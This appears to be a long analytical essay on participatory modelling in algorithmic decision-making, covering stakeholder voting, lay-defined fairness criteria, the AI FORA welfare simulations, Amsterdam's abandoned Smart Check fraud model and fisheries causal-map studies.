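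*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes the setting for WeBuildAI, a Pittsburgh non-profit, 412 Food Rescue, where each donation could go to any of hundreds of organisations. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and staff. They could not vote on every delivery, so a computer model of each person's preferences ranked the options for them. According to *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), WeBuildAI then combined the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher it comes in each ranking.

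Suppose there are three pantries and five voters. A voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drivers | Nearest pantry | Longest-waiting pantry | Poorest area's pantry |
| Two recipients | Poorest area's pantry | Longest-waiting pantry | Nearest pantry |
| One member of staff | Longest-waiting pantry | Poorest area's pantry | Nearest pantry |

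The nearest pantry gets 4 points, the one in the poorest area gets 5, and the one that has waited longest gets 6 and wins. Only one voter ranked it first, but the others all ranked it second. If the charity had counted only first choices, the other two pantries would have tied for first.

Now suppose that both recipients think all three pantries are bad choices because they close before people finish work. The recipients can still say which is the least bad, so their rankings stay the same. The result also stays the same, because every voter hands out exactly three points however much they dislike the options. Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi raised this problem in *What If I Don't Like Any of the Choices?*, objecting that asking people to rank the options they are given can hide their disagreement with the options themselves. In this example, it also hides a causal claim about opening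 hours, which the charity could easily have checked.

*The Right to AI* (2025) reports that, in WeBuildAI and a similar project, people who understood how and why a system used certain data were more inclined to trust and engage with it. Such trust is useful, but people can also trust a rule that sends food to the wrong place. *The Right to AI* also warns that people may tire of being consulted if the consultation has no effect.

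Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, combine preferences with predictions. Each stakeholder gives every pair of action and outcome a reward between 0 and 1. The system then calculates how good each action is for each stakeholder:

expected reward = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × reward for that action and outcome)

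A further rule, which can vary, combines the stakeholders' expected rewards into one decision. Suppose a loan applicant has a 40 per cent chance of repaying, and the rule adds the expected rewards of the lender and of someone who represents applicants. The lender assigns 1 to a repaid loan, 0 to a default and 0.5 to a refusal, so the lender's expected reward from lending is 0.4. A representative who has never defaulted might assign 1 to repayment, 0.5 to default and 0.4 to refusal, which gives lending an expected reward of 0.7 for applicants. The system then approves the loan, because lending totals 1.1 and refusal totals 0.9. A representative who has defaulted, and remembers the damage to their credit score, might instead assign 0 to default. This lowers applicants' expected reward from lending to 0.4 and the total for lending to 0.8, so the system refuses the loan.

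Vineis and colleagues report that their framework beat purely predictive systems on several measures in two case studies. But researchers can invent the rewards instead of collecting them from stakeholders, and the calculation could be correct even if nobody had consulted any borrowers. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), which presents the same framework, describes the aim as simulating a participatory decision process.

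Participants can overcome Robertson and Salehi's objection by helping to set the options. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a committee of citizens defined the kinds of impact that mattered to them. These categories became parameters of the algorithm that divided up a budget, and affected which projects received money. The charity's voters might similarly have added evening opening as something to consider.

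### Choosing between models

After builders choose a target and collect the data, they still make many smaller choices, and several options may be equally defensible. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked the public about some of these choices for the task of predicting whether Americans on low incomes had public health insurance.

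Participants could leave any of nine racial and ethnic groups out of the training data, as long as they kept at least one, which gives 511 possibilities. They had four options for using race and sex as inputs, four for grouping incomes, and two for the model, simple or complex. This makes 511 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 16,352 possible models, which the researchers call a multiverse. Participants also made four decisions about how to test a model. The researchers trained all 16,352 models and compared them with the participants' choices.

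Most of the 517 participants came through a music website, where they also played a game of spotting AI-generated songs. Those who chose which groups to include had 511 options, and about half kept everyone. Simson and colleagues contrast this with research on a well-known dataset about reoffending, where 38 of 59 studies left out some racial groups. The most popular model was a complex one that included everyone, used race and sex, and left incomes as they were. It came close to the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, where improving one means giving up some of the other.

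This is encouraging, but the most popular model was also the one produced by leaving the data unchanged. People may have chosen it because they understood the consequences or because changing the data sounded suspicious. The second most popular choice was to train only on data from white people, so a builder could not safely adopt whatever a large minority wanted. Participants split almost evenly between two measures of fairness. Unlike in WeBuildAI's rankings, they could suggest alternatives, and a few made detailed suggestions. But all 16,352 models had the same target, so no vote between them could have corrected a bad target.

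Most of these participants had no stake in the result. For *Nothing about us without us*, Shoop-Worrall, Cresswell and colleagues (2021) instead consulted twelve health professionals and seven people aged 14 to 22 with musculoskeletal conditions. The researchers had data on about 1,200 children with juvenile arthritis and wanted to group them by how their disease developed. Several models fitted the data well, and the researchers could not tell from statistics alone which groups were real.

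The young people first drew graphs of their own illness, which helped them read the researchers' graphs. They objected to models that combined everything into one score, because many of them had felt well when a doctor thought their disease was active, or unwell when the doctor thought it was not. The professionals also wanted separate measures, since they based treatment on only some of them. The researchers were unsure whether one extra group in the most complex model differed meaningfully from another. The young people thought the extra group described a distinct experience of the disease, and the researchers chose the most complex model, though under the usual statistical rule they would have chosen a simpler one.

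This is a good use of lived experience, because the young people could recognise a pattern that the researchers could not interpret. But people can also see meaning in noise, especially when a graph resembles something that happened to them. The researchers could test the extra group by checking whether it appears in a new set of patients.

### Fairness criteria

Affected people can also decide what counts as a fair result. A common rule is that the approval rate for one group must be at least 80 per cent of the rate for another. Under this rule, a lender that approves 50 per cent of its male applicants must approve at least 40 per cent of its female applicants.

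Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise to set fairness rules for a credit-rating model. Each person chose which attributes mattered, how to measure fairness for each and how much unfairness to accept. They considered many attributes beyond those the law protects and used different measures for different attributes, whereas experts often apply one measure to all of them. Their limits on unfairness varied but were stricter than the usual ones. Some participants wanted to design their own measures.

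In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, an overlapping team, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), helped 18 people define their own measures of fairness. Participants first described fairness in their own words. A researcher then explained eight existing measures, and participants used a prototype to turn their ideas into something a computer could calculate. If the prototype could not express an idea, a researcher wrote the code on the spot. Sessions averaged about 95 minutes.

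One participant defined this quantity:

P(model predicts good credit | credit is actually good, foreign worker, paid late in the past)

One criterion was the proportion of foreign workers with late payments but good credit whom the model rated correctly. A test that compared all foreign workers with everyone else could miss a problem that affects only this group. Other criteria concerned how the model reached its decisions, such as a rule that gender must not contribute to them.

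These criteria can reveal unfairness that experts did not think to look for, and a builder can then adjust the model. But the criterion about foreign workers is only as reliable as the dataset's record of whose credit was good, so it has the same weakness as the standard fairness tests. A rule against using an attribute also does little to guarantee fairness, as the health-care cost score showed.

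Very specific criteria are also hard to measure. The researchers held back 200 of the dataset's 1,000 people for testing. If 20 of them fitted a participant's description, changing the model's rating of one person would shift the result by five percentage points, which might exceed a strict limit.

Both studies used a public dataset, so no lender had to act on the results. A lender that did would have to reconcile the criteria, because improving a model on one measure of fairness can make it worse on another. If it applied the strict limits of all 26 people at once, probably no useful model would meet them, and the lender would have to decide whose limits to relax.

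## What happened when public services were modelled with the people involved?

Some welfare offices already use AI to help make decisions. They have to act on those decisions, unlike the people who set fairness rules for a credit-rating model. The project Artificial Intelligence for Assessment (AI FORA) looked for ways to design such systems with the people involved. Its researchers studied welfare decisions in Spain, Estonia, Germany, Iran, India, Nigeria, Ukraine, China and the United States. The project ran for three and a half years until December 2024 and received about €1.5 million from the Volkswagen Foundation, according to Mainz University's *How could artificial intelligence be used globally to increase fairness*.

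The project's first book, published in 2025, describes how officials in each country decide who gets help. Ahrweiler points out in *Participatory Artificial Intelligence in Public Social Services* that these decisions always favour some applicants over others, because there is never enough money for everyone, and that countries disagree about whom to favour. The second book, edited by Ahrweiler and Gilbert, presents the project's models.

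### Agents, games and seven steps

Most of these models are agent-based, like the one that researchers planned to build from the map of poverty in Baltimore. An agent-based version of the lender's model in the earlier section would keep a credit score for every borrower instead of one average score for each group. At each time step, every agent acts according to its rules and circumstances, and the modeller watches what happens to the whole population.

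Ahrweiler and Gilbert prefer agent-based modelling to system dynamics for welfare offices because officials deal with individuals and use their discretion. The outcome can depend on which official handles which applicant, and an average would hide that. However, the modeller has to supply a rule for everything an agent does, and the rule usually includes a number.

AI FORA paired the models with serious games, which people play in order to work on a practical problem. Players take the parts of officials or claimants and deal with imaginary cases. The full plan had seven steps:

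1. Map how a service makes its decisions now.
2. Build an agent-based model that follows the current rules.
3. Have stakeholders play a game based on those rules and propose better ones.
4. Run the new rules in the model, show the stakeholders what happens, and revise.
5. Apply the old and new rules to a synthetic population, made up of invented people who statistically resemble the real population.
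6. Train a machine-learning model to copy the decisions that the new rules produce.
7. Ask stakeholders to review the trained model.

The second book includes simulations from five of the nine countries. Martha Bicket of the University of Surrey, who worked on three of them, reports that only the Spanish team went through the whole sequence.

### Social workers in Catalonia

Some Catalan local authorities have tried the Self-Sufficiency Matrix, a form on which social workers score how well a person is coping in thirteen areas of life. It was meant to make decisions more consistent. In Ahrweiler and Gilbert's book, Albert Sabater and colleagues describe turning it into a simulation with twenty applicants and five clerks that ran for a hundred rounds.

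The simulation scored each applicant from 1 to 5 on six circumstances: income, housing, work and training, mental health, physical health and number of dependants. An applicant's total therefore lies between 6 and 30. The chapter describes 5 as high self-sufficiency, but the simulation's rules only make sense if 5 means high need. Applicants receive money in order of their totals, highest first, until the budget runs out, and each gets an amount equal to their total. Receiving money lowers one of an applicant's scores by a point. If an applicant receives none, one score rises by a point, and so does every score that is already 4 or more.

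Suppose the budget is 44 and three applicants have totals of 24, 20 and 15. The first two use up the money, and their totals fall to 23 and 19. The third applicant scores 4 for both housing and mental health, so their total could rise to 18 in one round. The model also makes small random changes, and it cuts the next round's budget if anyone is in critical need. It therefore contains a causal theory that neglected problems grow and the worst ones grow fastest.

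In the game, held in May 2023, players acted as clerks with too little money for every applicant. They soon reached quite different decisions about applicants with identical profiles. The players concluded that agencies needed a shared way of interpreting the matrix and that training on example cases could help. This matters for anyone planning to train a model on old matrix scores, because those scores partly reflect who filled in the form.

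The players also noticed that social workers routinely used criteria that were missing from the matrix, and they debated whether to add these criteria or change what social workers did. This is the project's clearest case of practitioners spotting something that a standard form had left out, but Sabater and colleagues do not name the criteria.

The results of the new rules are harder to interpret. Sabater and colleagues show scores for twelve applicants before and after one round. Eight got worse and four improved under the old rules, while all twelve improved under the new ones, and the researchers call the intervention highly effective. But the applicants started from different scores in the two runs, and the researchers do not list the rule changes in the chapter or say whether the budget stayed the same. In this model an applicant improves mainly by getting support, so nearly all twelve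 must have received it, which a bigger budget could have made possible without better rules.

The project then applied the new rules to a synthetic population and trained a neural network on the results. Bicket calls this a demonstration. She counts the Spanish case as complete, but her list of steps ends with the network, and neither her chapter nor the one by Sabater and colleagues describes stakeholders reviewing the network.

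### Students as jobseekers in Estonia

Estonia's unemployment insurance fund uses a tool called OTT to help its consultants judge how much support a jobseeker needs. The researchers could find few details of how it worked and had little access to people in the field. They made up a simpler scoring system for a role-playing game, which eighteen master's students played in Tartu in October 2024, fifteen as jobseekers and three as consultants. All had volunteered through a course on AI and social justice, and none had used the fund's services.

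A jobseeker got one point for each year of work experience, three for fluent Estonian, one for each other language, three for a driving licence, and one, three or five for education. More than 20 points put the jobseeker in the green category, 10 to 20 in the yellow and fewer than 10 in the red. Players did not know the scoring in the first round. The researchers then explained it, and the group could agree on changes from a prepared list.

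The list contained four changes. Experience would be scored in bands, with a maximum of five points. Jobseekers would lose three points for each person they cared for, half a point for each month out of work, and up to ten points for poor health, as judged by the consultant. With the new bands, the boundaries between the colours fell to 10 and 5. By the third round, the group had adopted all four changes.

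A jobseeker with fourteen years' experience, Estonian and one other language, a driving licence and only a school education would originally score 14 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 22, which is green. Under the new rules, experience counts for only 5, so the total falls to 13. Caring for one child and spending four months out of work reduce it to 8. If the consultant then takes off one point for health, the jobseeker is yellow with 7, but a consultant who takes off six would make the same person red with 2.

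In the game, different consultants reached different results for identical profiles. The extra questions described people's lives better but gave the consultants more to disagree about. Maris Männiste, Triin Vihalemm and Avo Trumm, who ran the game, also noticed that players became more focused on their own character's needs and less interested in sharing support fairly.

The students had better ideas than the four changes on the list. Some said formal education mattered little in many jobs, but none of the changes altered the points for education. They also suggested that each answer should determine the next question, so that consultants could follow up on what was unusual about a person. The charity's voters in the previous section were similarly limited, since they could rank the pantries but not object to the pantries' opening hours.

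The chapter reports no test of the students' rules in the simulation, which was finished in November, a month after the game. Real jobseekers might have objected to other things. The fund also could not have adopted the students' changes as they stood, because data-protection rules bar the actual tool from using health data.

### Asylum applicants in Germany

The German case was about asylum. Since 2017, the federal migration office has used software to help identify applicants' countries of origin from their dialect. Elisabeth Späth and colleagues interviewed refugees and held modelling sessions with nine people from organisations such as refugee councils and welfare charities. In four small groups, the participants imagined a refugee's route through the system and discussed what could go wrong. The researchers then built a model in which applicants register, have a hearing, wait for a decision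 and may appeal to a court.

Interpreters have a large effect in this model. An applicant with a well-matched interpreter has a 90 per cent chance of moving on from the hearing in each round. With a poorly matched interpreter the chance is 30 per cent, and with none it is 10 per cent. On average, applicants therefore spend about one round at the hearing with a well-matched interpreter, just over three with a poorly matched one and ten with none.

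Späth and colleagues varied how many cases an office could handle before it was overloaded, and ran the model a thousand times at each of four levels. The share of appeals that succeeded fell from 56.0 per cent at the lowest capacity to 55.8, 54.9 and 49.7 per cent as capacity rose. They conclude that better-equipped offices make fewer mistakes, but they had built this assumption into the model by giving applicants from overloaded offices a 70 per cent chance of appealing and a 70 per cent chance of winning. The simulation shows what follows from the assumption, so evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

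In the interviews and group sessions, a refugee who supports others said that people arriving in Germany get bad advice by word of mouth, and one of the nine experts had heard of people being told to say that they had no papers. Another expert described women who could not bring themselves to mention a rape at the first hearing and later had to explain their silence to a judge. An official's file would show the missing passport or the changed story, but not the reason for it. A system trained on such files could easily learn to treat both as signs of a false claim, and the experts worried about bias from this kind of missing information.

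Yet the simulation also leaves out these reasons, recording whether applicants have all, some or none of their documents but not why. Späth and colleagues put the reasons into invented life stories for two of the 135 simulated applicants, using quotations from the interviews. They also left AI out of the model because they could not find out how much the dialect software influenced decisions. Their warning that AI could make the process more opaque is therefore based on what people told them.

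The German team held a workshop in July 2024 with ten policymakers, academics and people from refugee councils and an integration organisation, and never turned its model into a game with revised rules. The participants thought it would be wrong to use technology to "optimize an unfair system", but were interested in AI that could translate documents, guide refugees through the process or speed up the recognition of qualifications. Like the heart-failure patients who redesigned a tool for doctors, they wanted technology to help the people using the service.

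The table shows how far each team got.

| Step | Catalonia | Estonia | German asylum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map the system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulate current rules | Yes | Simplified version, finished after the game | Yes |
| Revise rules in a game | Yes | Yes, with students | No |
| Test revisions in the model | Yes | None reported | No |
| Use a synthetic population | Yes | No | No |
| Train a prototype | Yes | No | No |
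| Stakeholders review it | None reported | No | No |

Bicket mentions practical barriers such as finding available stakeholders. She also says the German model covered so much of the asylum process that it became slow to change, and that the modellers had to use their own judgement for many of its rules.

### Does training on agreed rules remove old bias?

Ahrweiler and Gilbert say that a model trained this way copies the logic that stakeholders agreed on "rather than historical biases". This is partly right. The labels come from the new rules, so if past officials were harsher on migrants, the model is not trained to reproduce their decisions. This is a considerable advantage for a service with a record of unfair decisions.

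But the synthetic populations are supposed to match real demographic data, which may already have gaps. Suppose stakeholders agree to send outreach workers wherever most people need them. If the synthetic population copies clinic records like those of the two districts with equal need, this sensible rule would send all the workers to the district where more people already get help, and a model trained on the results would learn to do the same. A population based on a census would include people who never visited a clinic, but the researchers would still have to find out how many of them were ill.

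Sabater and colleagues found that the definitions in Catalan records changed over time, so "housing insecure" could mean different things in different years, and that some groups and areas were over-represented. They recommend asking social workers how data collection differs from the official procedure.

It is also unclear what the neural network adds. If stakeholders have agreed on explicit rules, a computer can apply them directly, and anyone can look up why an applicant was refused. A network trained on the results can at best match the rules, and it is harder to inspect. Training would make more sense if people had judged hundreds of example cases without being able to state their rule, or if the office had to make decisions with some of the information missing. Neither method can establish whether the chosen applicants would benefit most, because the applicants are invented and have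 no real outcomes to check. In the Catalan simulation, support always helps because the modellers built in that assumption.

Bicket says that stakeholders proposed changes and voted on them, but in Catalonia the researchers worked mostly with frontline social workers and policy officials. Social workers know a lot about claimants' lives, but they have an interest in rules that are easy to apply, and they don't meet the people who never come in. In a vote, a cause that only a few claimants know about could be lost, as the patients' bus journeys were when a clinic averaged everyone's maps. Elsewhere, AI FORA tried to include vulnerable people through "Safe Spaces" hosted by Benedictine monasteries. In a later chapter on Spain, Sabater and two colleagues suggest that affected groups could have a veto over the criteria, which would give them much more influence than a few votes in a workshop.

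### Peoria, 311 and a university

A chapter by Erik Johnston and Reeham Mohammed in the same book covers three other studies of public institutions. Only the one in Peoria, Illinois, used participatory modelling. Designers, frontline staff, community members and researchers mapped how AI worked within the city's health and social services. They found that some people could not use a service because they lacked transport, internet access or the right documents, problems that a better algorithm would not have solved. They also found that the technology suited people like its designers better than its intended users, who felt it had been imposed on them.

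The second study analysed requests to the 311 line, which people in poorer neighbourhoods often do not use. Johnston and Mohammed add that government staff sometimes file requests on residents' behalf, although the system is meant for residents. Some requests may therefore show where staff happened to go.

In the third study, Mohammed held focus groups with 57 students, instructors and administrators at a university. Georgia Tech reports that students were frustrated because nobody had consulted them about the rules on their use of AI. Participants also gave examples of bias in AI-written text, such as favouring male pronouns and replacing "black" with "marginalized", which is easy to miss because the replacement sounds considerate.

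Johnston and Mohammed compare the remedy to an immune system, in which people with different backgrounds watch for bias, the institution contains it, and everybody remembers it for next time. The comparison is a good argument for continuing to check a system after launch, but it is less helpful when people disagree about what counts as bias. The chapter does not report whether the map in Peoria led to any change in the services, though the researchers say that staff turnover and burnout made it hard to keep such partnerships going.

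### A fraud model in Amsterdam

Unlike AI FORA's network, Amsterdam's Smart Check assessed real applicants. The city had spent several years developing it and had followed most of the usual advice about responsible AI. The model was meant to identify welfare applications that needed investigating, a job that caseworkers were doing. Investigators can ask for bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of the applications they investigate turn out to have nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, which it thought could save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

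Unlike the Catalan network, Smart Check was trained on past cases. The data came from about 3,400 earlier investigations, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an analysis of the code and of results the city calculated for the journalists. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7 per cent of people. The model used fifteen facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

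The first bias test, in May 2022, went badly. The table converts the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants into numbers per thousand.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 44% | 26% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all those flagged | 33% | 40% |

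City officials chose to compare the second row because they wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. On this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be investigated needlessly. The other rows describe the same model and the same people, but the gap is about 70 per cent in the third row, and in the last row the model looks biased against Dutch applicants. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

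The team corrected the model by changing how much weight each past case had in training. They gave less weight to cases in which a non-Western applicant had needed investigating, and more to similar cases with Western applicants. For cases with nothing to investigate, they did the opposite. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew.

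The city then used the model on all incoming applications, from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports. Now it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly any better at finding errors than the caseworkers' had been. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have reduced the number of investigations by raising the score needed to trigger one, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. In late November 2023 the city announced it was dropping the model.

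The city deserves credit for setting up a test that the model could fail and for acting on the result, but it has been slower to update its public records. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, marks Smart Check as out of use. As of September 2025, the entry still said that the model could judge which applications to investigate better than a member of staff could.

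### Did the objectors want a better model or none?

Long before the pilot, the people whom Smart Check would affect had told the city to stop. The Participation Council was a fifteen-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represented them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that city staff presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021 and returned for two more meetings. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop some that could introduce bias, including age.

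The council objected to the experiment itself. In March 2022 it wrote that "such an experiment affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It also argued that screening everyone was disproportionate, because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project, and it went ahead.

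A more accurate model could have partly met the objection about proportion. If caseworkers flag 70 applicants in every thousand and more than half of them have done nothing wrong, a model that flagged only 40 and found the same errors would spare 30 people an investigation. The city hoped for something like this. But greater accuracy could not meet the objection about rights. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the council, told the journalists that everyone on it had been against the plan. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also thought the plan's problems could not be fixed. The council wanted no model of this kind, and the changes it won did not amount to consent.

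Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, and thought the group was too emotional about the benefits system. He may have been right about the council. But the emotion followed a scandal a few years earlier, involving an algorithm, in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Van der Vliet also asked whether the system would be to her advantage or disadvantage. In the pilot, applicants as a whole faced more investigations.

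Henk Kroon, who helps claimants at a welfare union, worried that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal, one possible safeguard, raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

Claimants would not necessarily reject every model. Amsterdam asked them to comment on Smart Check, a system for choosing whom to investigate, after the city had already chosen the system's target. In the accounts of those meetings, nobody invited the council to map why applications contained errors. Claimants might have pointed to confusing forms or missing paperwork, and the city could then have offered help before anyone needed investigating. The case therefore shows what happened when a city consulted people about a plan, but it provides little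 evidence of what would have happened if they had helped to frame the problem.

In July 2024, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credited the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use, although the council's main advice had been to abandon the algorithm. The mayor and aldermen had proposed repealing the council's ordinance on 12 December 2023, a couple of weeks after the city dropped Smart Check, and Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) published the repeal. The timing does not show that Smart Check was the reason. Former members of the old council cannot join its successor, under rules published by Gemeente Amsterdam (2025). An amendment in October 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), reserves at least six of the new council's twelve seats for clients or representatives of their organisations.

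## Do models built with stakeholders turn out more accurate or fairer?

Amsterdam's Participation Council persuaded the city to drop some variables from Smart Check, but the model still wrongly flagged more women than men. Participation can change one thing about a model without improving another, so it helps to distinguish four possible results: accuracy, fairness, learning and use. Suppose the clinic's staff and patients finish their map and agree that hard journeys cause missed appointments. The map is accurate if easier journeys would reduce missed appointments. The clinic's decisions are fairer if lifts go to the patients who most need them, including those who never came to the workshop. The staff have learned something if they now know about the buses. And the clinic has used the map if it buys a minibus because of it.

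Each of these can happen without the others. Twenty people can agree on the wrong cause, and a clinic can ignore an accurate map.

### Pike anglers and scientists

Some of the most careful work on accuracy concerns fishing. In *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020) asked whether the users of a fishery could jointly produce a causal map as good as one by scientists. They used fuzzy cognitive maps in which 218 people in north-western Germany (135 anglers, 52 managers of angling clubs and 31 fisheries managers) showed what affects the number of northern pike. According to *A long road to shared understanding*, by Arlinghaus, Gray and colleagues, one of the researchers had collected these maps in 2010 for another project and then shelved them. Seventeen fishery scientists drew maps of the same subject, and the researchers used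 the average as the right answer.

They compared the maps in several ways. The simplest used only strong links, meaning those with a weight of at least 0.33:

share matched = strong links in both maps ÷ strong links in either map

The pooled map of all 218 people matched about 70 per cent of the strong links. Maps pooled from only one type of participant matched between 53 and 63 per cent, and a map pooled from random maps matched about 30 per cent. The researchers also ran 10,000 simulations in which they changed some factors at random. On average, the full pooled map's predictions were closer to the scientists' than those of any single-type map. Pooling offset the leanings of anglers, who had put unusual emphasis on angling pressure, and of both kinds of manager, who had emphasised the pike's habitat.

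Mixing worked much better with some pooling methods than with others. The lead researcher's dissertation, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems* (Aminpour Mohammadabadi, 2020), reprints the study with scores for five methods. Each error in the table is a fraction of the largest error for any group, and each score is one minus the average of the two errors.

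| Way of pooling the 218 maps | Error in structure | Error in predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average over everyone | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Average within each type, then average the three results | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| The same, with more weight on the smaller types | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Average within each type, then take the geometric mean | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Average within each type, then take the median | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

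The last method produced a map close in structure to the scientists' map. Its predictions were less impressive, with an error still more than 60 per cent as large as the worst group's.

When everyone's maps were averaged together, the combined map got worse once the sample grew beyond a certain size. Aminpour and colleagues think this happened because people in the same role influence each other, so a larger sample accumulates their shared biases. Another possible explanation is that their method averages each link only over the people who drew it, so more anglers add more mistaken links, which aren't weakened by the people who left them out. Taking the median of the three types' maps removes any link that only one type drew.

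Unfortunately, this method would also remove the buses if the clinic used it to pool the maps of patients, receptionists and doctors. Suppose patients gave the link from hard journeys to missed appointments a weight of 0.8 and nobody else drew it. The three groups' values would be 0.8, 0 and 0, so the median would be 0, however many patients drew the link. The method whose results agreed best with the scientists is therefore bad at finding a cause that only one group knows about.

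### What counted as the right answer

The scoring has the same weakness. Suppose the scientists' map has 20 strong links, and the anglers draw all of them plus five true links that no scientist has noticed. The anglers would score 80 per cent, because only 20 of their 25 links match. If they had known only what the scientists knew, they would have scored 100 per cent.

Such a test can show that anglers know what scientists know. This is useful for a fishery that nobody has studied, which was the case the researchers had in mind. But people propose participatory modelling for machine learning because the people affected may know things that experts don't, and in this test such knowledge would have counted as error.

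Aminpour and colleagues say they cannot claim the reference map represents the best available science. They also warn that their participants were unusually well informed. German anglers have to take a 30-hour course, and 85 per cent of the fisheries managers in the sample had completed a further course in managing fisheries. Some of the participants' agreement with scientists may therefore come from these courses.

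The participants also started with a standard list of factors that the researchers had compiled with help from anglers and experts. They could add factors on blank cards, but most of what belonged in the model had already been identified. Builders of data-driven models often go wrong when identifying what belongs in the model.

In a second study, Aminpour and colleagues asked people about striped bass in Massachusetts, giving them five factors to start with but letting them add any others. In the dissertation version, the researchers invited people at random from contact lists, and 32 completed a map online: 13 recreational fishers, 11 commercial fishers and 8 managers. Eight fisheries experts then rated four pooled maps on a seven-point scale without knowing whose they were. The table shows their average ratings, converted to percentages.

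| Pooled map | Rating of causal links | Rating of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial fishers | 43% | 39% |
| Recreational fishers | 48% | 39% |
| Fisheries managers | 55% | 50% |
| All three types | 65% | 75% |

This was a better test in one respect, because an expert can recognise an unfamiliar link as plausible even if a fixed answer key would give it no credit. But the ratings are still opinions, and a rating of 65 per cent does not mean that 65 per cent of the links were correct.

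It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from diversity. The mixed map drew on more people than any other and was the only one to use the median to filter out unusual links. A fairer comparison would have split a single type, such as recreational fishers, into three arbitrary groups and taken the median across them. The published version partly separated these influences by simulating many virtual groups, and diverse groups again did better when measured against an existing model for managing the fishery.

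The researchers also found more feedback loops and other complex patterns in the mixed map than in random maps of the same size. This shows that the map was complex, but an inaccurate map can also have many feedback loops.

The choice of benchmark matters even more in a study of bonefish in Florida. Jones, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder diversity matters*, used a survey in which 210 anglers and fishing guides rated the quality of the fishing at points between 1975 and 2015. They measured error against the average of all 210 people. Random samples of 66 people came within about 3 per cent of that average, and samples of 20 came within about 7 per cent. Recreational anglers made up 172 of the 210, so their average was bound to be close to the overall one. The guides spent about 200 more days a year fishing than the anglers, yet their error was more than twice as large. If the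 guides' greater experience made them right where they differed from the anglers, the method still counted the difference as error.

Jones and colleagues say that the survey's overall trends match other data from the region. They also cite earlier work by Gray and others in which 33 angling club members estimated the mix of fish sizes in their fishery, and field data showed the estimates to be accurate. Such a match is less likely to happen by chance than a match on overall trends. But estimating how many large fish there are is still easier than explaining why there are fewer than before.

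Outside fisheries, the benefits of diversity are less consistent. NOMIS Foundation's *Diversity discovers better problems, not just better solutions* (2021) reports that researchers have struggled to show that more diverse groups reliably produce better solutions. As its title suggests, diversity may help more with choosing problems than with solving them. That would fit what happened in the Data for Black Lives group, whose members turned a model of an algorithm's accuracy into a model of who gets treated.

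### Workshops and ordinary meetings

Evaluations of group model building have mostly measured its effects on participants. Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom reviewed 107 cases in *Group model building effectiveness* (2002) and found that teams assessed and reported their projects in widely different ways. Dwyer and Stave wrote in *Group Model Building Wins* (2008) that about 88 per cent of the cases had positive results.

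There are good reasons to discount that figure. Most of the cases were single projects with nothing to compare them to. If participants rate their agreement at 5 out of 10 before a two-day workshop and 7 afterwards, but an ordinary meeting of the same length would have had the same effect, the modelling contributed nothing. People who have given up two days may also be reluctant to say they wasted them, and those who found the workshop useless may have left before the questionnaire. The modellers usually write the reports, and they have little reason to publish a failure.

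Dwyer and Stave compared two groups that advised on urban growth in Las Vegas from 2004. Seventeen citizens met 21 times with professional facilitators. Between 12 and 15 local government staff met 42 times with Dwyer and Stave, who used group model building. The two researchers judged that the staff group communicated better, managed conflict better and came closer to consensus.

That result could have come from holding twice as many meetings, or from the second group being all government staff. Dwyer and Stave were also evaluating their own work. Their count of what people talked about is more informative. They classified 1,657 comments from the citizens' meetings and found that fewer than 5 per cent were about the causes of the problem, while more than 40 per cent were about solutions. The modelling group moved from the problem to its causes and then to solutions. The method does seem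 to get people to discuss causes, which an ordinary consultation can apparently neglect for a year.

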